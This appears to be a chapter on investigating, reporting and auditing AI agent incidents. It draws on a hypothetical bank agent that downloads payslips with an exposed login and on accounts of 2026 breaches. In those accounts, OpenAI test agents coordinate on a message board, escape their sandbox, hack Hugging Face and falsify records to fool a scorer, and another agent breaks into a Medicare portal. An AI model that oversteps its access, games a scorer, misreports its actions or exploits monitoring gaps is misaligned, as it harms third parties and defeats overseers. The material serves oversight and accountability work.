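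Investigators have to explain the circumstances that led to the incident as well as the agent's decision. The applicant's careless upload set off the incident, but the bank had also told the agent to confirm every salary, given it a web tool that could reach any site, and never tested it with a login in a file. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has proposed questions for such investigations. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents. They should also look for causes in the model's training and check whether the planned fixes address them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

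Finally, the bank adds an entry to its risk register and a test to its test suite. For the test, it can plant made-up logins in test applications and count how often the agent uses one. It should plant several hundred, since a few clean runs are weak evidence. In the meantime, it should limit the web tool to approved sites.

### What a useful report contains

The payroll company needs a short notice on Tuesday. The developer, the regulator and other banks can learn more from a full report later.

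| | First notice, same day | Full report, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent used an exposed login and downloaded 60 payslips | The sequence of actions, with trace identifiers |
| Times | Download at 02:10, alarm at 09:05, web access removed at 09:20 | Also when the payroll company cancelled the login and when the 60 people were told |
| Agent | Model, version and tools | Also its instructions, stored notes and permissions at the time |
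| Extent | One known run, search under way | 3 runs out of 41,000 that included a salary check |
| Cause | Unknown | Instruction to confirm every salary, unrestricted web tool, no relevant test |
| Missing evidence | Older logs not yet searched | 200 runs without a full trace |
| Changes | Web access removed | List of approved sites, new register row, new test |

The times when the bank noticed the incident, acted on it and told others need separate entries, because a single "response time" would hide which step was slow. The number of affected runs needs to appear with the total number of runs, since 3 out of 41,000 and 3 out of 50 call for different responses.

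Suppose one of the 3 runs took place in May, and the agent got nothing because the login had expired. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. It belongs in the report because the agent behaved just as it did later, and the bank could have learned the same lesson without exposing anyone's payslip. But the bank shouldn't use the number of near-miss reports to judge whether the agent is getting worse, because a rise may only mean that staff have become better at reporting.

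### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that there had been several near misses.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store, which agents had been using to leave each other notes since May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the notes in the package store, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

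The store crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems, using credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in the company's software. They obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

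Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but at first it couldn't tell which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

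A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI back to ExploitGym. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they could match the parts only after sharing their findings. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

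OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it recognised the connection, but that was more than three weeks after the alarm of 27 June. The responders had seen the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of its existence and significance when testing resumed. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI has since reversed its default and now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of receiving a severe alarm that it is false. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is a judgement made with hindsight, and someone would still have had to act on the alert. Stopping the agents also took more than one attempt. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything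 using the family of models mainly responsible, but then found another version still running, which they shut down on 29 July.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis.

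About 1,200 agents used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them (58%) took part in the attack. These 700 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, most of which never came across the board. But of 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, over 90% quickly joined in.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

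OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, the investigators could learn how agents attacked but not what share of them did. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, by searching for any agent that had used the board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the transcripts are missing some of it. The bank could use the same check on its own logs.

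In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record to show a different command or result from the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they can't rule out subtler ones. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

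OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it gives little basis for judging whether they would do it again.

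### The Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, which raised the alarm itself, the victim of an OpenAI agent's breach in Australia did not notice it. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), the agent was researching medical spending. One public body's website blocked it from some non-public data, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent copied non-public statistics and internal files, but the data were aggregated and contained no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

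| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days | OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion during the run |
| From discovery to notice | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days | OpenAI knew but hadn't told the government |
| From email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI used an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day |
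| From first reading to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency that runs Medicare began checking the report after a weekend |

The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack. This is a good reason to search old traces after any serious incident. Anthropic told the Australian parliament that it had also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of government websites.

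Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He explained the email by saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. The company had just alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, which he credited to monitoring agents during tests.

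If OpenAI had told the government within 48 hours of discovering the Medicare breach, the delay before notice would have been 56 days instead of 84, because 54 days passed before OpenAI discovered it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't require a company to look for incidents, so it works only alongside monitoring.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

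Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the voluntary code of practice does.

| Incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
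| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are for a first report, which may be incomplete, and they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Under the code, the company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The bank's first step, copying everything before making repairs, would help it comply.

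The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in 2026 the EU postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 also depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before then. The bank may face an earlier deadline for the 60 payslips under EU data protection law, which generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities.

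Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, mainly covering death, injury and catastrophic risk, along with models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the agents falsified records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer.

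Australia did not require companies to report AI incidents when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. In November 2026 its government accepted the recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of AI incidents by a fixed deadline. It hasn't said how long companies will have or, as Infobae points out, what would count as a model out of control.

### What aviation does differently

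In the United States, aviation uses separate systems for near misses and accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People trust the system partly because NASA doesn't regulate them. Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence and looks for causes rather than deciding who is liable.

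AI incident databases work differently. The AI Incident Database, for example, is public and relies largely on news coverage. It is useful for finding kinds of failure to add to a risk register, but it can only include incidents that somebody has already made public. The Medicare breach could not have appeared there for three months, and no news article would have contained the agent's trace. Neither a public database nor NASA's system can show how often failures happen, because both depend on what people choose to report.

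AI has no equivalent of an accident investigation board. METR is now investigating incidents at Anthropic too, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders see and which risks they examine. The researchers and officials who met in Singapore are at an earlier stage, listing shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI as a research priority (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

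Confidential reporting also won't work for AI without changes. Pilots usually report what they saw and did themselves. The person who notices an agent's failure is often an employee with a log that belongs to the company, and she may lose her job, rather than a licence, for reporting it. A reporting system for AI would need to protect her from her employer as well as from the regulator.

### Liability and secrets

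Companies may keep quiet about an incident because a report can become evidence against them and may reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that other attackers could use. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had already gone to the police, although its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent.

The bank can estimate the financial incentive. Suppose it expects to pay $300,000 in fines and claims if it reports the payroll incident, and $600,000 if someone else uncovers it first. It puts the chance of that at 20%. Silence then costs

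0.20 × $600,000 = $120,000

on average, so a bank that cared only about money wouldn't report. If the law reduced the cost of a prompt report to $100,000, reporting would become the cheaper choice. Raising the cost of concealment to $1.6 million would also work, but only if the bank really believed that someone had a 20% chance of finding out.

Australia may use both approaches. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The review also proposed a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful activity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. These measures could conflict, because a frank report about missing safeguards might help prove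 the offence, so the law should state whether prosecutors may use it. Protection also shouldn't remove the 60 colleagues' right to compensation, or companies could use prompt reports to avoid paying the people they harmed.

Staged disclosure addresses most of the concern about secrets. The payroll company is told immediately which login the agent used. The regulator receives the technical details in confidence, other banks learn what to test for, and the public report comes out after the payroll company has fixed the problem. On 6 July, OpenAI similarly told the developer of its package store about a weakness well before publishing anything.

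The bank should set a date for each stage at the start, because otherwise it could keep postponing the public stage. It should also agree the dates with the other organisations. In Australia, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

Some details may have to stay secret permanently, but investigators can still tell readers that something is missing. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account of their investigation, except the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators therefore stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and marked where it had withheld details of how the main model was trained and used.

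## Who the auditor is, what it may see and who pays

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI chose which outsiders to let in, supplied the transcripts they read and could remove passages from their account. The bank should settle who its auditors will be, what they may see and who can cut passages from their report before any incident occurs, because it won't yet know which findings it would want to withhold.

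### An internal team, a contractor or an outsider

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its agent searched the sanctions list before every approval. Its internal audit team can open any trace, read the stored notes and ask the compliance officer why she waived a document. But the team's budget comes from the directors who announced the agent to shareholders, so the team may be slow to conclude that the bank should switch the agent off. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that internal audits get better access and cooperation than external ones but can produce false assurance, or "audit washing". The study included interviews with 35 auditors, but this comparison comes from earlier research.

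A bank that buys an AI agent from a developer could hire a consulting firm to audit it. The firm sees whatever the contract allows and may know how other banks' agents fail, but it wants the bank to renew the contract. The bank can also do the audit itself. It sees every run on its own accounts but not how the developer trained the model. If its managers have spent a year installing the agent, they have an interest in believing that it works.

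An independent third party, such as a non-profit or a university group, has less reason to please the bank but usually sees less. Even if it takes no fee, it can become dependent on access, and the risk of losing that access gives it a reason to soften a harsh report. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledges that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

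The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Developers have an interest in saying so, but the point also holds for the bank, because an outsider who visits once a year can't check the agent daily. The internal team can run the weekly tests, and the outsider can repeat a sample of them and look for what the team left out.

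### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an audit's independence is a matter of degree. They grade it from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology (the "substrate") the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Evidence |
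|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with fingerprints held by an outside witness |
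| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from a protected environment that proves which software produced them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own summaries, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0. If a vendor won't say which model it uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1.

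The technology grade matters because similar models tend to share blind spots, as Anthropic's two shop agents did. Suppose the bank's agent misses 10% of forged passports, and so does an AI auditor that checks its work. If p is the miss rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share of forgeries that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

The share of forgeries that get through ranges from 1% with no correlation to 10% with perfect correlation. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, 4.9% of the forgeries get through.

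More auditors of the same kind add little. If n auditors have correlation ρ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, this never reaches 2, however many the bank adds. An officer who reads the passports herself shares no software with the agent, so she is probably worth more than a fifth copy of the same model. She isn't fully independent either, since an excellent forgery is hard for everyone.

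Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of the faults an agent missed would be caught and reported under different auditing arrangements. An internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs reports 5.9% of the faults in the categories it can see, and none in the categories that tampering can hide. An external firm that uses the agent's model family on tamper-evident logs reports 8.9% in its worst category. An internal team with different technology and the strongest evidence reports 51.6%.

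These percentages follow from assumptions and don't measure real audits. For example, the 5.9% is based on the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and it ranges from 2% to 16% as the assumptions vary. The results also show a weakness in the overall grade. The internal team with 51.6% gets a 1, while an audit that scores 2 on every scale gets a 2 but reports only 45.8% in its worst category. Under a more cautious assumption about different technology, the 51.6% falls to 30.6% and the order reverses. The bank should therefore ask for all three grades instead of relying on the lowest.

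An auditor can get a high grade for independence without examining the system thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades how much assurance an audit provides, in four levels that run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A regulator's auditor who spends three days at the bank could score well on independence but still provide little assurance.

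### What each kind of access can support

An auditor with little access can still support some claims about the bank's agent.

| Access | A claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The agent approved 2 of 40 forged test passports | Whether it treats real applicants the same way |
| Traces | The agent searched the sanctions list in every recorded approval | What the log left out, and what caused a change in the model |
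| Intermediate versions of the model | The misreading first appeared in a version from March | Whether anyone at the developer noticed |
| Documents and staff interviews | The developer saw the fault and released the update anyway | Problems that nobody mentioned or wrote down |
| Embedding | The developer's release checks work as it describes | Whatever remains off limits, and anything that changes after the evaluators leave |

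Each row assumes the auditor also has the access in the rows above it. For example, an auditor with interviews but no traces would have only people's recollections as evidence.

Querying a model has become weaker evidence of how it behaves as models have got better at recognising tests. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in May 2026 that external evaluators therefore need deeper access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise call for evaluations that examine a model's internals. The version an outsider tests matters too. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, as saying after its early work with GPT-4 that it would need to train the final version further itself before it could reliably judge the risks of the model OpenAI launched.

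Training records can answer questions that no test of the finished model can. For instance, if a model scores well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, outsiders need the training data to tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test, according to John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*).

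Time also limits what an auditor can claim. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. A voluntary standard called AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

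OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of what an auditor can find with more time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it learn how the system was built, and later tested the released product. It found two security weaknesses that it at first thought attackers couldn't use. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

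Developers have reason to limit access, since a copied model or training method could be worth billions to a competitor. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as hidden test questions. The bank's auditor, for example, could expose its forged passports to the developer if it must run its tests on the developer's computers. Evaluators can make access less risky for developers by controlling access to what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff.

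Few developers of deployed agents publish evidence that outsiders have tested their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them and no published results of internal safety tests for 25. Some developers may have commissioned outside tests and kept the results private, but then buyers can't read them. The index covers only well-known products, so these proportions can't be generalized to all agents.

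### Evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works at a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

The clearest published result comes from a small pilot at OpenAI. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The two could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used devices that stayed there. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. An auditor who could only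 query the model would have had little chance of finding that weakness.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators weren't free to reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The pilot is therefore evidence that the weaknesses existed in July, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI has fixed them.

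Anthropic was the first to announce a continuing arrangement. In mid-September it appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The plan covers model evaluations, adversarial tests and assessments of whether models behave as intended, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

On 14 October METR proposed terms for such work. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that for experiments on unreleased models, METR asked for about the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions would have. METR wanted to survey a developer's models broadly for misaligned behaviour, which can reveal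 failures nobody has noticed. It also wanted to investigate particular incidents, which can show how a known failure happened.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't block METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Evaluators in two other tiers get less access, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

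OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessments. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access to approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, which is less than METR had proposed |
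| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment, the most clearly structured, will test four claims: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't provoke it, models haven't attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Each claim needs different evidence. Apollo needs training data and records of what training rewarded for the first, and logs of internal use for the third. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because a log with no signs of subversion is weak evidence if subversion wouldn't show up in it.

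OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish a finding based on a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week in May, but Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report the gap. It can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

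Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers say these terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter an employee with bad news about a manager from writing.

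OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. This fairly describes a first attempt. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an outsider with an employee's access would be unusually well placed to do. The evaluators had not reported any findings when OpenAI announced the assessments.

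METR has also tried an assessment that isn't tied to a model's release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whole companies, each of which provided its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it is closer to continuous auditing than a pre-launch test is. METR could disclose only the private information that the companies approved.

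### What the bank can take from this

Most of this work concerns models and agents that developers use internally, often before release. When the bank's agent has gone wrong, the cause has usually been something an evaluator at the developer would never see, such as a note about a student or a zero from the credit bureau. The bank therefore needs an auditor with deep access to the bank itself. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

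The bank can borrow Apollo's claims almost directly. To check whether the agent waives proof of address without good reason, an auditor could test these:

1. Nothing in the agent's instructions or stored notes encourages it to waive the document.
2. Persistent or deceptive test applicants can't talk it into doing so.
3. It has done so in no more than 1 in 200 real approvals.
4. The monitor would flag such a waiver.

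Suppose the monitor correctly flagged 4 unjustified waivers in 1,000 approvals, an apparent rate of 0.4%, which is within the limit. The auditor then plants 50 unjustified waivers, and the monitor flags only 20 of them, or 40%. The real number in the 1,000 approvals was therefore probably nearer 10, or 1%, so the third claim fails because of what the auditor learned when testing the fourth.

The bank won't get to inspect the developer's training runs, and a thousand customers couldn't all do so anyway. Apollo suggests an independent third party could review such sensitive material and report only its conclusion. One assessor could then tell every bank, for example, whether the developer had trained the new model on the public set of forged passports. Each bank would still have to check its own instructions, memory and suppliers.

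### Paying the auditor

Accenture's appointment started a dispute over its financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and since December 2025 the two companies have also run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that a firm doing other substantial business with a developer shouldn't also supply that developer's embedded evaluators. Accenture and Anthropic didn't address the possible conflict in their announcements, according to NPR.

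Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. One practical reason to tolerate some ties between auditors and AI companies is that a rule against every past connection would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR's chief executive has said it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI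 systems?*.

The evaluators' demand is narrower than that. A former employee can sell her shares, and Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company. Neither step would remove Accenture's own interest in Anthropic while the two companies remain partners.

An ordinary audit fee has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 a year from auditing the bank's agent. If it reports good news, the chance that the bank replaces it next year is 10%, and if it reports a serious failure, the chance is 40%. The bad report costs the firm

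0.30 × $200,000 = $60,000

on average in the next year alone. If the firm also sells the bank $5 million a year of other services and would lose those as well, the cost rises to about $1.6 million. No one at the firm has to be dishonest for this to influence a borderline judgement.

The bank can reduce the pressure while still paying the fee. It can sign a three-year contract that doesn't allow it to dismiss the auditor over a finding, have its board hire the auditor rather than leaving that to the team that runs the agent, and buy nothing else from the auditor's firm. Even with these measures, the bank can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

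An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the company's fee, but the donations may run out, and it still depends on the company for access. Alternatively, every bank that uses such agents might pay into a pooled fund according to how many times it runs them, and the fund would hire the auditors. A bank couldn't punish its auditor by withholding payment, but the banks together might still press for lenient audits if they controlled the fund's board.

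Governments can also pay, as they do for CAISI and AISI. Public bodies don't need to sell anything to the companies they test, but their budgets and priorities change with governments, and they are unlikely to have time to audit every bank's agent. Finally, a regulator or another third party can assign the auditor, no matter who pays. A favorable report then no longer helps the auditor win the next contract, and this option has the best experimental evidence behind it.

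### An experiment with environmental auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to choose and pay private firms to audit their pollution each year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years.

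Under the new rules, the plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected accurate reports to have consequences.

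This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can change what they report and what the audited companies then do. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment and repeat measurements. A bank that copied only the fixed fee might see little improvement.

Repeat measurements can also be used in some audits of the bank's agent. A second auditor can read the same 100 traces or, if the bank has preserved the version that was tested, run it on the same 40 forgeries. A judgement that a model wouldn't deceive its developer is much harder to recheck, because no instrument gives a correct reading to check it against.

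The auditors in Gujarat could measure the smoke but often reported different readings. AI evaluators, however, may lack the access, time or methods to find a problem, and better pay rules won't fix that. Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms to choose from, so it seems feasible for checking whether an agent searched a sanctions list, but not yet for studying a new model's internals.

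### What an audit report has to state

An audit report needs to state what the auditor tested and how widely the result applies. OpenAI says that the most useful evaluation reports state which claim the test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. It also says that an agent's performance depends on the software around the model, so the report has to describe that software too. For the bank's agent, the main entries might look like this.

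| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and criterion | The agent searched the applicant's full legal name before every approval |
| System and period | Agent version 4.2 with its instructions, memory and tools, from 1 March to 31 May |
| Auditor and money | An outside firm that the board chose, a fixed fee of $200,000, no other business with the bank |
| Independence | 2 for control, 3 for technology and 2 for evidence |
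| Access | All stored traces and six staff interviews, but no access to the developer |
| Result | 11,748 searches complied and 12 didn't, out of 11,760 approvals with a full trace |
| Reliability of the auditor's method | It found 47 of 50 planted violations and wrongly flagged 2 of 500 sound runs |
| Not checked | 240 approvals without a full trace |
| Redactions | One paragraph about fraud rules, removed at the bank's request |
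| Validity | Until the next change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Responsible person | A named auditor who was free to withhold the opinion |

The reliability entry needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because an auditor who flagged every run would find all 50 planted violations without showing the bank which runs contained them. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for the two rates together for this reason. They also insist that a person, not an AI system, issue the opinion.

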